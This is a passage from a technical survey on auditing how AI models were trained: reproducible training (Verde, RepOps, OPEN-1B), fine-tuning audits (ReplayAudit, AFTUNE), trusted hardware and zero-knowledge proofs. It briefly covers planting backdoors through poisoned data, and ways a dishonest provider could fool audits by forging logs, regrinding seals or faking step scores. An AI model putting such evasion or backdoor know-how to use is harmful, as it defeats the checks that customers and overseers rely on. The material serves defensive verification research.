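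Hashing a large model after every step would take too long. For a model with 8 billion weights, Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per hash on a CPU. Their companies instead save a limited number of checkpoints, N, and send the referee all N hashes at once. When the referee has found the interval where the runs diverged, both companies re-run it with N more closely spaced checkpoints. With N = 100, three rounds are enough for a million steps, because 100³ is a million. The extra training for each company, as a fraction of the original run, is

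1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + ... = 1/(N - 1)

This is about 5% for N = 20 and 1% for N = 100, but a larger N requires more storage. A hundred copies of 8 billion weights at four bytes each take 3.2 terabytes, and storing Adam's running averages as well would triple that.

Even one step of a large model may be too much for the referee, so Verde continues the search inside the step. A training step is a long series of operations, mostly matrix multiplications, each of which takes its inputs from the checkpoint, the data or an earlier operation. The companies hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee looks for the first operation on which their records differ. The records can disagree about three things:

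- **The operation itself.** The referee compares both records with the definition of the model.
- **An input.** The referee asks for proof that the input came from the checkpoint or from an earlier operation, on both of which the companies agree.
- **An output.** The referee performs the operation and compares the results.

Only a disputed output requires much computation, and Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Each checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from these operation records, so a company can't present records in the search over operations that contradict the hashes it gave in the search over steps.

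If at least one company is honest, the referee is guaranteed to accept its result. If all of them are dishonest and disagree, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that company's false result. If they agree on the same false result, there's no dispute, and nobody checks it. Arun and colleagues therefore want companies that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as companies renting the same data centre might.

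A developer that wants to use Verde to prove a claim about its own model needs an independent party to repeat the entire training run. Settling a dispute takes little computation, but a dispute can arise only after that second run. The total computation is therefore at least twice that of training alone, and the second party needs the complete dataset and code.

### A library with a fixed order of operations

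Verde works only if honest companies get the same bits on different chips. Arun and colleagues built a software library for this called RepOps, short for "reproducible operators". In a matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a sum of products. The sums don't affect each other, so a chip can calculate them in parallel and in any order. But within each sum, RepOps makes every chip add the products one after another in the same order.

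This requires no log of rounding choices and no higher precision. It also doesn't depend on how far two chips can diverge in one operation, whereas a rounding log fails if the difference spreads beyond the extra digits. Arun and colleagues raise this objection to the 2024 method, and it is fair because the evidence for that method's limits comes from tests on a few chips.

The 2025 version of RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and one graphics processor at a time. Compared with ordinary software, it took 67% longer to train a Llama model with 1 billion weights on an A100 processor, and nearly five times as long on a T4, which has less memory.

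### Imitating a graphics processor on a CPU

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shifts the extra work to the auditor. The developer trains at full speed with ordinary software. The auditor uses a CPU to imitate the developer's graphics processor exactly, and only has to know which type it was.

The hard part is that the details of how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores add and round are only partly public. These are the units that make matrix multiplication fast. Badash and colleagues give the example

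65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 - 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The correct answer is 0.002. An A100 gives 0.0020, but an L40S gives 0, because the small numbers disappear next to the large ones.

The researchers used this loss of tiny values to work out the order of addition. They gave some of the products in a sum large values that cancel out, and gave the others tiny values. A tiny value survives only if the large products have already cancelled when the chip adds it. By trying every possible group, they found that Ampere chips add the first eight products to the running total and then the last eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all 16 at once. Other tests showed that Ampere chips keep 24 binary digits during these sums and Hopper chips keep 25, and that both cut off the remaining digits instead of rounding.

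With these rules, the CPU program matched the processors on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. Badash and colleagues also report perfect matches for 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, but they haven't yet run a complete model this way. Operations such as attention need more reverse engineering, and so does training spread over many chips. Badash and colleagues also report that chips of the L40S's generation add in the same way as Ampere chips, which include the A100, so it isn't clear why the L40S and A100 gave different answers in the example.

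A CPU is also much too slow to repeat a whole training run. The method seems better suited to a scheme like Verde, where the referee has to check only one multiplication and may not own the right processor.

### How OPEN-1B fixes every operation

Gensyn's OPEN-1B, released in September 2026, takes the opposite approach and makes fast chips follow rules that any machine can. Gensyn wants to build a machine-learning network from many untrusted graphics processors. Donaghy and colleagues extended reproducible training from one graphics processor to a cluster, and their version of RepOps produces the same bits on NVIDIA processors, ordinary CPUs and Apple chips. To do this, they had to resolve many small differences between machines.

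| Source of the difference | Rule in OPEN-1B |
|---|---|
| Order of addition | The same fixed order on every device |
| Multiplying and then adding | Always round twice, once after each operation |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | Treat them as zero, as Apple chips do |
| Random draws | Calculate each one from the seed and its position |
| Averages | Multiply by a stored reciprocal instead of dividing |

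The multiplication rule matters because many chips can multiply and add in one operation that rounds only at the end. Suppose a machine with three significant digits computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The product is 1.0201, so the machine gets 0 if it rounds before subtracting and 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. Compilers choose between the two methods on their own, and their choices vary from chip to chip.

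An ordinary random number generator computes each number from its previous state. When a graphics processor splits this work between thousands of parallel lanes, the number each lane gets depends on how the processor divides the work. OPEN-1B uses a counter-based generator, which computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Any machine can therefore produce the millionth number without producing the earlier ones.

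The data order works on a similar principle. Random number generators choose which source (web pages, code or mathematics) supplies the next document, and shuffle the files in each source and the documents in each file. The software joins the chosen documents into one long stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. It then assigns each window to a processor by dividing the window's number by the number of processors and taking the remainder. Window 20 goes to processor 20 in a cluster of 48 and to processor 4 in a cluster of eight, but it belongs to the same training step in both.

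This fixed order also makes it harder to choose batches that imitate an earlier, secret run. A developer could still try different seeds, although OPEN-1B uses 42, a common choice. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, changing one document reshuffles the whole dataset. OPEN-1B's shuffling depends on the names of the sources, not the documents' contents, so replacing one document can leave the order of the others unchanged. The auditor then has to replay the step to notice the replacement.

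The last obstacle is the cluster itself. OPEN-1B trained on 48 H100 processors in six machines, and at each step the cluster had to add up the gradients from all of them. The standard software for this chooses an order that depends on the layout of the cluster. When Donaghy and colleagues repeated one of its sums on a single device, the relative error was only about 10⁻¹¹, but that is enough to change the hash. They wrote a replacement that adds the gradients of the eight processors in each machine in numerical order, then combines the six totals as

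((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6)

An auditor with one device does the work of each of the 48 processors in turn and adds the results in the same pattern, because a simple running total would round differently. To save memory, the audit program combines each pair of totals as soon as both are ready and keeps the others on disk.

During training, the cluster hashed the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step and saved a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. At each restart, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the first attempt. This is a useful test of repeatability, although it doesn't show that a different type of chip would also produce matching hashes.

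Repeating even part of an ordinary training run doesn't produce identical weights. *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* is a set of checkpoints from a re-run of the first 37,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B, an open model similar to OPEN-1B. The re-run started from the same checkpoint as the original, but its later checkpoints aren't identical. According to the accompanying notes, this is because language model training is nondeterministic.

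### What repeatability cost

OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens. The run lasted 29.5 days, 27.8 of which were spent training. The processors ran at about 5% of their theoretical speed. Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with ordinary PyTorch, using the same model design and data, with hashing turned off.

| Software and number format | Tokens per second, 8 processors | Tokens per second, 48 processors | Share of theoretical speed, 8 processors |
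|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 | 40.5% |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 | 129,100 | 3.3% |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers (used for OPEN-1B) | 42,100 | 217,500 | 5.9% |

OPEN-1B's software was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch on eight processors and 5.2 times slower on 48. The gap is smaller on the larger cluster partly because PyTorch loses more of its time there to the slow network between machines, so a faster network could widen the gap again.

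The comparison also leaves out the hashing, which took about six seconds of each 28-second step in the main part of the run. With hashing on, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch without hashing. Over the whole run, hashing took more than five days. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of this time by calculating the hashes on the graphics processors instead of copying the data to the CPU.

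RepOps was 12 times slower than PyTorch in BF16 on eight processors, whereas the 67% slowdown reported in 2025 was for 32-bit numbers on one A100. A likely reason is that ordinary BF16 training gets most of its speed from Tensor Cores, and RepOps can't set the order in which they add numbers internally. Adding integers involves no rounding, so every order gives the same total, and OPEN-1B could therefore use the Tensor Cores for its 8-bit integer multiplications.

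Switching to integers made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the same model trained with PyTorch in BF16. A nat is a unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms, and a gap of 0.2 means the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on (geometric) average. The paper's fitted loss curve suggests that OPEN-1B would need roughly five times as much training data to reduce its loss by that amount, though this extrapolates far beyond the measurements. The gap comes from the 8-bit format, not from the fixed order of operations, but Donaghy and colleagues chose the format to make the fixed order practical, so it is fair to count the gap as a drawback of their repeatable training.

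The 8-bit format also made training less stable. In an earlier run, the gradients began to grow steadily after about 116 billion tokens, because the 8-bit version of one attention calculation was returning zeros. Rounding up or down at random is a common remedy for instability in low-precision training, but ordinary random rounding would make the run unrepeatable. The researchers changed the calculation and the model's design instead.

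OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a standard set of tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. Most of the difference is probably because OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens. But slow software is one reason OPEN-1B was trained on so few.

Larger clusters may add further overhead. On six machines, adding up the gradients between machines in a fixed order took 3.5 times as long as with the standard software, compared with 1.1 times on two. The increase is partly because the pairing method works best when the number of machines is a power of two, which six is not. The tests did not include clusters of more than six machines.

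### Replaying the run on one processor

A single H100 can replay any part of the run, and the training speeds give an idea of how long this would take. Eight processors in one machine handled 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,260 each. A step in the main part of the run has 4.72 million tokens, so one processor needs

4,720,000 ÷ 5,260 ≈ 897 seconds

or about 15 minutes. Steps in the last tenth of the run are twice as large and take about half an hour. For all 80,957 steps, which cover 400 billion tokens, one H100 would need about 880 days, or 2.4 years. Hashing would add to this, and a laptop would take far longer.

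Checking a single step usually takes much longer than 15 minutes, because the release has full checkpoints only every 100 steps. To check the 60th step after a checkpoint, the auditor must first replay the 59 before it. Checking a randomly chosen step in the main part of the run takes about 12.6 hours on average. It therefore makes sense to check a whole 100-step interval, which takes about 25 hours. The hashes for each step then show exactly where any mismatch begins.

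Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing this work among many independent auditors. The run has 810 intervals, so 810 people with one H100 each could cover most of it in about a day and the rest in two. They would need to coordinate, because if everyone chose intervals at random, covering all of them would take about 5,900 replays on average.

Anyone who relies on these volunteers also has to trust their reports. If a volunteer falsely reports a mismatch, someone else can easily expose it by replaying the same interval and, as in Verde, narrowing the dispute to a single operation. A false report of a match doesn't start a dispute, so every interval needs at least one honest auditor. The only way to make that more likely is to have several people replay each interval.

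A lone auditor can still make spot checks. Replaying eight random intervals would take one H100 a little over eight days and give about a 1% chance of finding a single false step. Exact replay makes each check decisive, but it doesn't help the auditor choose the interval that contains the false step.

### How much of the run outsiders can check

Donaghy and colleagues call OPEN-1B the first fully auditable open-source language model. They write that the run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". A hash alone can't prove this, because it can be computed from a false record as well as a true one. The proof comes from replaying the training steps, and the paper doesn't say how many steps outsiders have replayed. The paper doesn't show that an audit has taken place, but it does show that one is possible, which is a real advance over other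 open models.

The software is another weakness. The release includes the training code and the audit program, but Donaghy and colleagues describe the RepOps library as "proprietary". An auditor who can't inspect the library has to trust it. If it contained a mistake or a deliberate alteration, the same fault would occur in both the training and the replay, and the hashes would match even though neither run performed the operations the developer declared.

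If another group wrote its own library and got the same hashes as OPEN-1B, auditors would no longer have to rely on Gensyn's code. The paper explains many of the rules such a library would have to follow, and the group could check its hashes against OPEN-1B's to see immediately whether it had reproduced them all.

Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the result. All nine OPEN-1B researchers work there, as do most of the Verde researchers. According to its documentation, Gensyn offers a related product called REE, which gives each model run a receipt that anyone can use to check the output. Ortega, Decker and Boneville promote it for testing models, checking other companies' work and settling markets. This interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the paper is open about the slowdown and the loss in quality. But most of the evidence on overhead and reliability comes from the company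 that sells the technology, so independent replays would be especially valuable.

Finally, volunteers can replay a step only if the developer publishes its training text, the full checkpoint before it and the code. OPEN-1B's developers could release all of these because they used public datasets and wanted to give the model away. A company with licensed or secret data could instead let one trusted auditor work inside its data centre. That auditor could replay the whole training run for a model of OPEN-1B's size in about 18 days, but only with as many processors as the developer used.

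## ReplayAudit, AFTUNE and sealed records of fine-tuning

Checking eight random intervals of OPEN-1B's training takes a single processor more than a week. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, is easier to audit because it is short. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps in about six minutes on one graphics processor.

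A short run can still change how a model behaves. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Heng Jin and colleagues give the example of an employee who plants a backdoor by adding data to the training set, then deletes that data after training.

Many companies also pay someone else to fine-tune their models. According to Jin and colleagues, customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service. The provider often keeps the weights, so customers can judge the model only by its answers. A customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples might receive a model trained for one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work, and rough tests might not show the difference.

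In these arrangements the provider acts as the developer, and the customer or its appointee acts as the auditor. The customer supplies the declared data, so the provider can't attribute the weights to a different dataset. A developer that fine-tunes its own model would have to commit to its data before training to give an auditor similar protection.

### Seal first, then draw

ReplayAudit, the system that Xia and colleagues built for such audits, has five stages:

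1. Before training, the two sides publish hashes of the dataset and the specification, which covers the base model, the settings and the number of steps. They also agree on how many steps the auditor will check and on the rule for choosing them.
2. During training, the provider hashes a record of every step. The record covers the batch, the complete training state before and after the step, the reported loss and the size of the update. Every few steps, the provider also saves a full checkpoint.
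3. When training ends, the provider seals the log. It sends the auditor one short record with the last hash in the chain of steps, their Merkle root and a hash of the final weights. The auditor acknowledges the seal.
4. The auditor waits for the next value from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. It combines this value with the last hash in the chain to draw the steps.
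5. For each chosen step, the provider hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches and records that follow it. The auditor replays the training up to the chosen step and compares every result with the log. A missing file counts as a failure.

The order of the third and fourth stages matters because a provider that sealed the log after learning which steps had been drawn for audit could carry out those steps properly and invent the rest.

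The provider could also try to cheat by preparing many seals. Suppose it has falsified 100 of a log's 200 steps, and the auditor will check ten at random. Only about one draw in 1,300 misses all the false steps. But the draw depends on the last hash in the chain, which the provider can alter by changing the random bits mixed into a record. If the beacon's value were already public, the provider could quickly try a few thousand versions and seal one whose draw missed every false step. Using a beacon value published after sealing prevents this, provided that the auditor accepts only one seal.

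Jin and colleagues warn of a related leak when the auditor starts checking before training ends. The provider can see how often the checks run and which parts they cover, then make its changes where a check seems least likely. They recommend that the auditor wait until the provider has submitted every hash. In Liu and Sharma's method, the training record is sent to the auditor during training because it is too large to keep on the training machine. This also stops the provider from revising the record at the end.

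### Why the seal covers more than the weights

If a log sealed only the weights, the provider could choose the rest of the training state after the draw. Adam's update for each weight is roughly the learning rate times the running average of the gradients, divided by the square root of the running average of their squares. The provider could therefore choose averages that make a replay turn one logged checkpoint into almost any other. If the state of the random number generator were also unsealed, the provider could try many states and keep one that fit a false record.

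Xia and colleagues therefore seal the running averages, the generator's state and the position in the data along with the weights. To test this, they altered the averages or the data position in copies of an honest log, then recomputed all the hashes so that each copy was consistent. The replay still exposed the changes. In separate tests on a tiny model, leaving out the hash of the specification let a provider swap the base model unnoticed, and leaving out the hash of the batch let in undeclared data.

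Sealing a checkpoint doesn't prove that training produced it. If the provider edited the checkpoint's weights directly, the auditor can find the edit only by replaying the interval that ends at that checkpoint.

### Exact replay on matching hardware

ReplayAudit requires a replay to match the log exactly, which leaves a forger no margin of error to exploit. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps from three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, and every bit matched the log.

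They achieved this with much less overhead than OPEN-1B, whose software was five to seven times slower than ordinary PyTorch. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model took 13% to 50% longer than usual, depending on the length of the training texts. Nearly all of the extra time came from making the processor's operations repeatable, while hashing and saving added less than 1%. However, the auditor needs the same type of processor and the same software as the provider, whereas anyone can replay OPEN-1B on different hardware.

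The checkpoints took little storage because the tests used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to some of them. One full checkpoint for the 7-billion-weight model took about 61 MB.

The researchers tested the whole procedure on a 100-step run with three planned falsifications. These were a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. After the records were sealed, a random draw picked ten steps to check, including 35 and 51. The replay confirmed the first seven of the ten and failed at step 35, where the log gave an update size of zero and the auditor got 0.085. By then the auditor had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, 40% of the training time. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 exposed the other two falsifications. The test shows that the parts work together, but a single draw is little evidence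 of how often an audit would succeed.

### Looking for unusual steps

An auditor might need fewer checks if the log showed where to look. ReplayAudit gives each step a score based on the change in loss and the size of the update. For each of these, it calculates

z = |value - median| ÷ typical deviation

and the score is the sum of the two z values. The 15% of steps with the highest scores form a flagged group, which gets about 80% of the checks. With ten checks on 200 steps, eight fall among the 30 flagged steps, and the auditor draws the other two at random from all the steps not yet chosen.

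Xia and colleagues tried this on 200-step runs with the 7-billion-weight model, altering five steps in each. In three runs they quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, and the flagged group contained nine of the 15 altered steps. Ten checks then had a 64% chance of selecting at least one altered step, compared with 23% for a purely random draw. In three other runs they skipped the updates, and the flagged group contained only one of the 15. The chance of selecting at least one altered step was then 5% in two of the runs and 30% in the third.

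The provider writes the figures that determine the scores, so it can seal false ones. When the researchers replaced the figures at altered steps with ordinary-looking values, none of those steps was flagged. The auditor then needed 92 checks for a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 74 under a random draw. A replay would expose the false figures, but only at the steps replayed.

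The researchers also measured how long complete audits took on a 100-step run of a model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Alteration the audit is designed to find | Checks, random draw | Checks, flagged steps favoured | Audit time, random draw | Audit time, flagged steps favoured | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | -49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | -67% |
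| 5 updates skipped | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

The researchers set the number of checks to give at least a 90% chance of selecting an altered step, which they could do only because they knew which steps they had altered. A real auditor doesn't know this, and one who chose 12 checks to catch changed learning rates would be much less likely to catch skipped updates. The times also come from a single honest run, which the researchers audited repeatedly with different draws.

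For runs this short, replaying every step once may be better than sampling, which becomes more useful as runs get longer. The log had a checkpoint every five steps, and 37 random steps typically fall in about 18 of the 20 intervals, so the auditor repeats most of the run anyway. When the researchers checked all 100 steps, their software repeated some intervals several times and replayed 395 steps in 766 seconds, or about 1.9 seconds per step. At that rate, replaying each step once would take about 190 seconds, compared with 265 seconds for the random sample, and would find every false step.

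The tested system also lacks two parts of the design. The auditor's own computer, rather than a public beacon, drew the steps after the seal. This is adequate for an auditor who trusts that computer, but it gives outsiders no proof that the draw was fair or that the seal came first. The system also does not prove that each batch belongs to the committed dataset. It checks only the batch's hash and position, which link the batch to the log. A separate 20-step test on a tiny model used a real beacon value and caught a fabricated step.

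### Checks inside the provider's machines

ReplayAudit's auditor sees the base model, the checkpoints and the training data, which a company that sells access to a secret model won't allow. One alternative is a zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning, such as the one Akgül, Borg and colleagues propose in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, instead runs the checks in a protected part of the provider's own processor.

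This protected part is a trusted execution environment. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't read or change what is inside it. An auditor can check remotely which program it contains, through a procedure called remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the main steps. The processor hashes the program and its configuration, adds a fresh random number from the auditor, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the program the auditor expects, the auditor knows what the machine loaded.

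AFTUNE trains the model on ordinary graphics processors because training inside the CPU's protected area would be far too slow. Training ViT-Large, an image-recognition network, took 211 seconds there instead of 7, and the larger language models did not fit in the 16 GB of protected memory.

AFTUNE divides the training by layers as well as by steps so that each check fits in the protected area. One block might cover four layers for eight steps. The provider saves the numbers that pass between neighbouring blocks in each direction, along with the weights and optimizer state at intervals, and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks. The checking program in the protected area loads each one, verifies the hashes, repeats the computation and checks that the results match within a tolerance. The customer learns only whether each block passed.

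The chip's signature covers only the checking program. The provider computes the training hashes itself, so they prove nothing until a check confirms them. Each block's inputs are the outputs of its neighbours, and these links lead back to two fixed points: the customer's own hash of the data, and a hash of the base model that the provider published before the contract. Early publication stops the provider from preparing a base model to attack one particular customer, but it doesn't protect against a base model that already contains a backdoor aimed at everyone.

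The table shows what this took for every 2,048 training examples, with blocks of four layers by eight steps.

| Model | Ordinary training | Training with AFTUNE | Stored data | Protected check of one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 s | 76 s | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 115 s | 135 s | 206 GB | 78 s |

These figures are for a simple optimizer without Adam's running averages. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, the training overhead for the Llama model rose from 21% to 33%, and checking one block took 83 seconds.

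The Llama run has roughly 130 blocks. Checking them all in one protected environment would take about an hour and 45 minutes, while the training itself took little more than a minute. The provider can check many blocks in parallel because the checks don't depend on each other's results, but most customers would check only a sample.

The chance of catching a cheating provider then depends on how many blocks are affected and how many are checked. According to Jin and colleagues, checking 5% of the blocks gives an 87% chance of catching a provider that skips a quarter of the steps. A provider that edits a tenth of the weights at one step may affect only one block, so even checking half of all blocks gives a 50% chance.

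Poisoned data enters through the first layers, so the researchers suggest concentrating checks on those blocks. They report that a 10% sample has a 98% chance of detecting that a provider has replaced a tenth of the examples in a dataset. Their formula gives this result only if the sample is 10% of all the blocks. That is enough to check about 13 of the 16 blocks that take in data, so the customer would in effect be checking most of the dataset.

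AFTUNE's tolerance is another possible weakness. In the researchers' tests, planting a backdoor took weight changes many times larger than the rounding differences between the two machines. But they compared a single weight change with the error in a replay. They didn't test a provider that adds a small change in the same direction in every block, which Fang and colleagues' work on forged logs suggests a careful forger might do.

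### Training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can also protect the training itself, in which case the auditor doesn't need to sample. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a partial version of this for older graphics processors. The CPU's protected area holds the weights, the optimizer state and the random numbers throughout training. An unprotected graphics processor calculates the gradients, and the protected program recomputes a random selection of them. The provider can't edit the weights between steps, but it can still return false gradients, which the random checks may miss.

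Newer graphics processors have a protected mode of their own. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, combine an NVIDIA H100 in this mode with Intel's TDX, which protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. After fine-tuning, the processor signs a statement that covers

- the software in the virtual machine;
- the configuration of the graphics processor;
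- hashes of the base model, the settings and the fine-tuning data;
- a hash of the finished model.

This comes close to a signed claim that these weights came from this data. The protected program carries out every step, so nobody outside it can falsify any of them as long as the hardware works as promised.

Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, and the provider could alter a file on disk after the program has hashed it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record when the training program reads it. They combine the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same product in any order:

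h(record 7) × h(record 2) × h(record 5) = h(record 2) × h(record 5) × h(record 7)

This suits training, which reads records in random order. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, so the provider can't swap two records without being detected. The final product shows which records the program read but not in what order, so the auditor has to rely on the signed program for that.

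The researchers report that measuring and signing added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Some tasks slowed down much more, such as calculating statistics for a large dataset on disk, which took about 74% longer. The baseline was the same protected machine without measuring and signing, so these figures leave out the slowdown from the protection itself.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured that slowdown on eight NVIDIA B200 processors. Training two models with about 40 billion weights took 11% and 13% longer in protected mode. With 8-bit numbers, the slowdown was 24%. All of the extra time was spent encrypting traffic between processors.

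Asad and Grunseid both work for the company Confidential.ai, and independent figures for training are scarce. Other groups have measured the slowdown when a model answers questions. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found a slowdown of 4% to 8% on an H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5% to 20.2% under heavy use. Asad and Grunseid give 1% to 3% for well-configured systems, but 30% to 40% for standard software without their adjustments. The differences seem to depend more on software and workload than on any fixed overhead from the protection.

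These measurements come from single machines, which are enough for many fine-tuning jobs. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, protected mode blocks the fast direct transfers that graphics processors in different machines normally use, so the data must pass through the CPUs. They didn't measure how much this would slow a cluster.

### What the auditor still has to trust

A valid signature identifies the program but doesn't show that the program does what the developer claims. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a program's hash provides assurance only if someone has audited the source code and can rebuild exactly the same program from it. A training program could contain a few lines that mix in undeclared examples without hashing them, and the chip would still sign its statement. The auditor therefore has to inspect the training code, including the large software libraries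 it uses. This is still easier than inspecting billions of weights, and one inspection covers every run that uses the same program.

The auditor also relies on Intel and NVIDIA, which design the protection, control the keys behind the signatures and supply the reference values that auditors use to check them. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume both companies' hardware works correctly and leave physical attacks out of their analysis.

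Researchers with physical access to such machines have broken protections of this kind, so the auditor has to trust whoever controls the site as well as the chip maker. If a developer trains in its own data centre, the auditor has to trust the developer. The developer's signed statements would be stronger evidence if a third party guarded the building.

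## Zero-knowledge proofs of training, from logistic regression to language models

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker or whoever controls the data centre. The developer trains on any machine and then computes the proof, a file the auditor can often check in seconds without seeing the weights or the data. If even one training step didn't follow the declared recipe, the check would almost certainly fail. But computing the proof usually takes far longer than training the model.

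### What the proof establishes

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of proof a company could give about a model. A proof of training shows that the weights came from running a declared procedure on committed data. A proof of testing shows that a committed model achieved a reported score on a declared test set, and a proof of inference shows that a particular answer came from a particular model.

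In a proof of training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, c_D, a commitment to the final weights, c_W, and the recipe, R, which fixes the starting weights, the settings and the seed. It then proves that it knows a dataset D and weights W for which

commit(D) = c_D, commit(W) = c_W and train(D, R) = W

Lavin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, define the properties that such a proof needs:

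- Completeness: if the claim is true and both sides follow the procedure, the auditor accepts.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no developer with feasible computing power can make the auditor accept, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns nothing except that the claim is true.

The developer also has to show that it has the data, not merely that suitable data exists. Lavin and colleagues call this stronger property knowledge soundness. A hash is so short that countless datasets share any given one, even though nobody can find two of them. Some unknown dataset with the right hash might happen to lead to the same weights, so proving only that such a dataset exists would mean little.

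Many proof systems also depend on public parameters generated from a secret random number, and anyone who keeps that number may be able to forge proofs. To prevent this, several parties usually generate the parameters together, so that nobody can recover the secret if at least one of them destroys its share. A sceptical auditor could take part, or insist on a system with a transparent setup, which requires no secret.

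### One training step as equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers between 0 and a very large prime, and counting starts again from 0 when a result reaches the prime. The basic operations are addition and multiplication, so to prove a training step, the developer has to write it as equations that use only these numbers and operations.

Take the one-weight model again, with a starting weight of 10, a batch of 2 and 6, and a learning rate of 0.1. To avoid decimals, write every value in tenths, so that the weight w is 100 and the examples x₁ and x₂ are 20 and 60. The step becomes

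g₁ = w − x₁

g₂ = w − x₂

20w′ = 20w − g₁ − g₂

The factor of 20 comes from the learning rate of one tenth and from averaging over two examples. The gradients are 80 and 40, so the right-hand side of the last equation is 2,000 − 120 = 1,880, and the new weight w′ is 94, which represents 9.4. A developer who claimed 95 would fail the check, because 20 × 95 is 1,900, not 1,880.

The developer has to supply every intermediate result as well as the answer. In Lavin and colleagues' worked example, calculating a²b² + b²c² takes six equations, one for each multiplication or addition. A training step for a network with a billion weights involves several billion multiplications per token.

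To spare the auditor from checking these equations one by one, the developer encodes its numbers as polynomials and commits to them, then shows that the equations between the polynomials hold at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false claim is very unlikely to pass. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a number system with about 2²⁵⁴ possible points. If the degree were a million, a false claim would pass with a probability below 10⁻⁷⁰.

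A proof has a great advantage over spot checks, which usually miss a single false step. One false equation makes the proof's polynomials disagree at almost every point, so it doesn't matter how few steps are false or where they are.

The random point must be chosen after the developer commits to its polynomials, or the developer could choose polynomials that agree at that point. To avoid sending messages back and forth, the developer can calculate the point by hashing its own commitments, a method called the Fiat-Shamir heuristic. It could try many commitments until the hash gives a point where the polynomials happen to agree, as a provider might with ReplayAudit's seals, but this would take something like 10⁷⁰ attempts.

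### Rounding, ReLU and softmax

The numbers in the example were chosen to come out whole. If the batch is 2 and 5 instead, the gradients are 80 and 50, and the last equation gives 20w′ = 1,870. The new weight would be 93.5 tenths, which the developer has to round. The equation then needs a remainder, r:

20w′ + r = 20w − g₁ − g₂

Rounding down gives w′ = 93 and r = 10. But w′ = 50 and r = 870 also satisfy the equation, so the developer must prove that r is between 0 and 19. No simple equation expresses "less than 20" when numbers wrap around at a prime. The usual solution is a lookup argument, which proves that a hidden number appears in a public table of allowed values. Every rounding step needs such a range check, and training a neural network in whole numbers requires constant rounding to stop the values from growing.

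ReLU, a common operation between the layers of a network, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is easy for an ordinary chip but awkward for a proof system that works modulo a large prime, where −7 is represented as the prime minus 7 and looks like any other large number. Earlier systems replaced ReLU with squaring or a polynomial approximation, which changed the network the developer could train.

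Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, keep the exact operation by having the developer supply two extra values for each input z: its size, z′, and a sign, s, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Three equations then cover both directions of training:

z = z′ × (2s − 1)

output = z′ × s

gradient passed back = gradient received × s

For z = −7, the size is 7, the sign is 0 and the output is 0. The developer also has to prove that s is 0 or 1 and that z′ isn't negative. Otherwise it could supply z′ = −7 and s = 1, which satisfy the first equation but give an output of −7.

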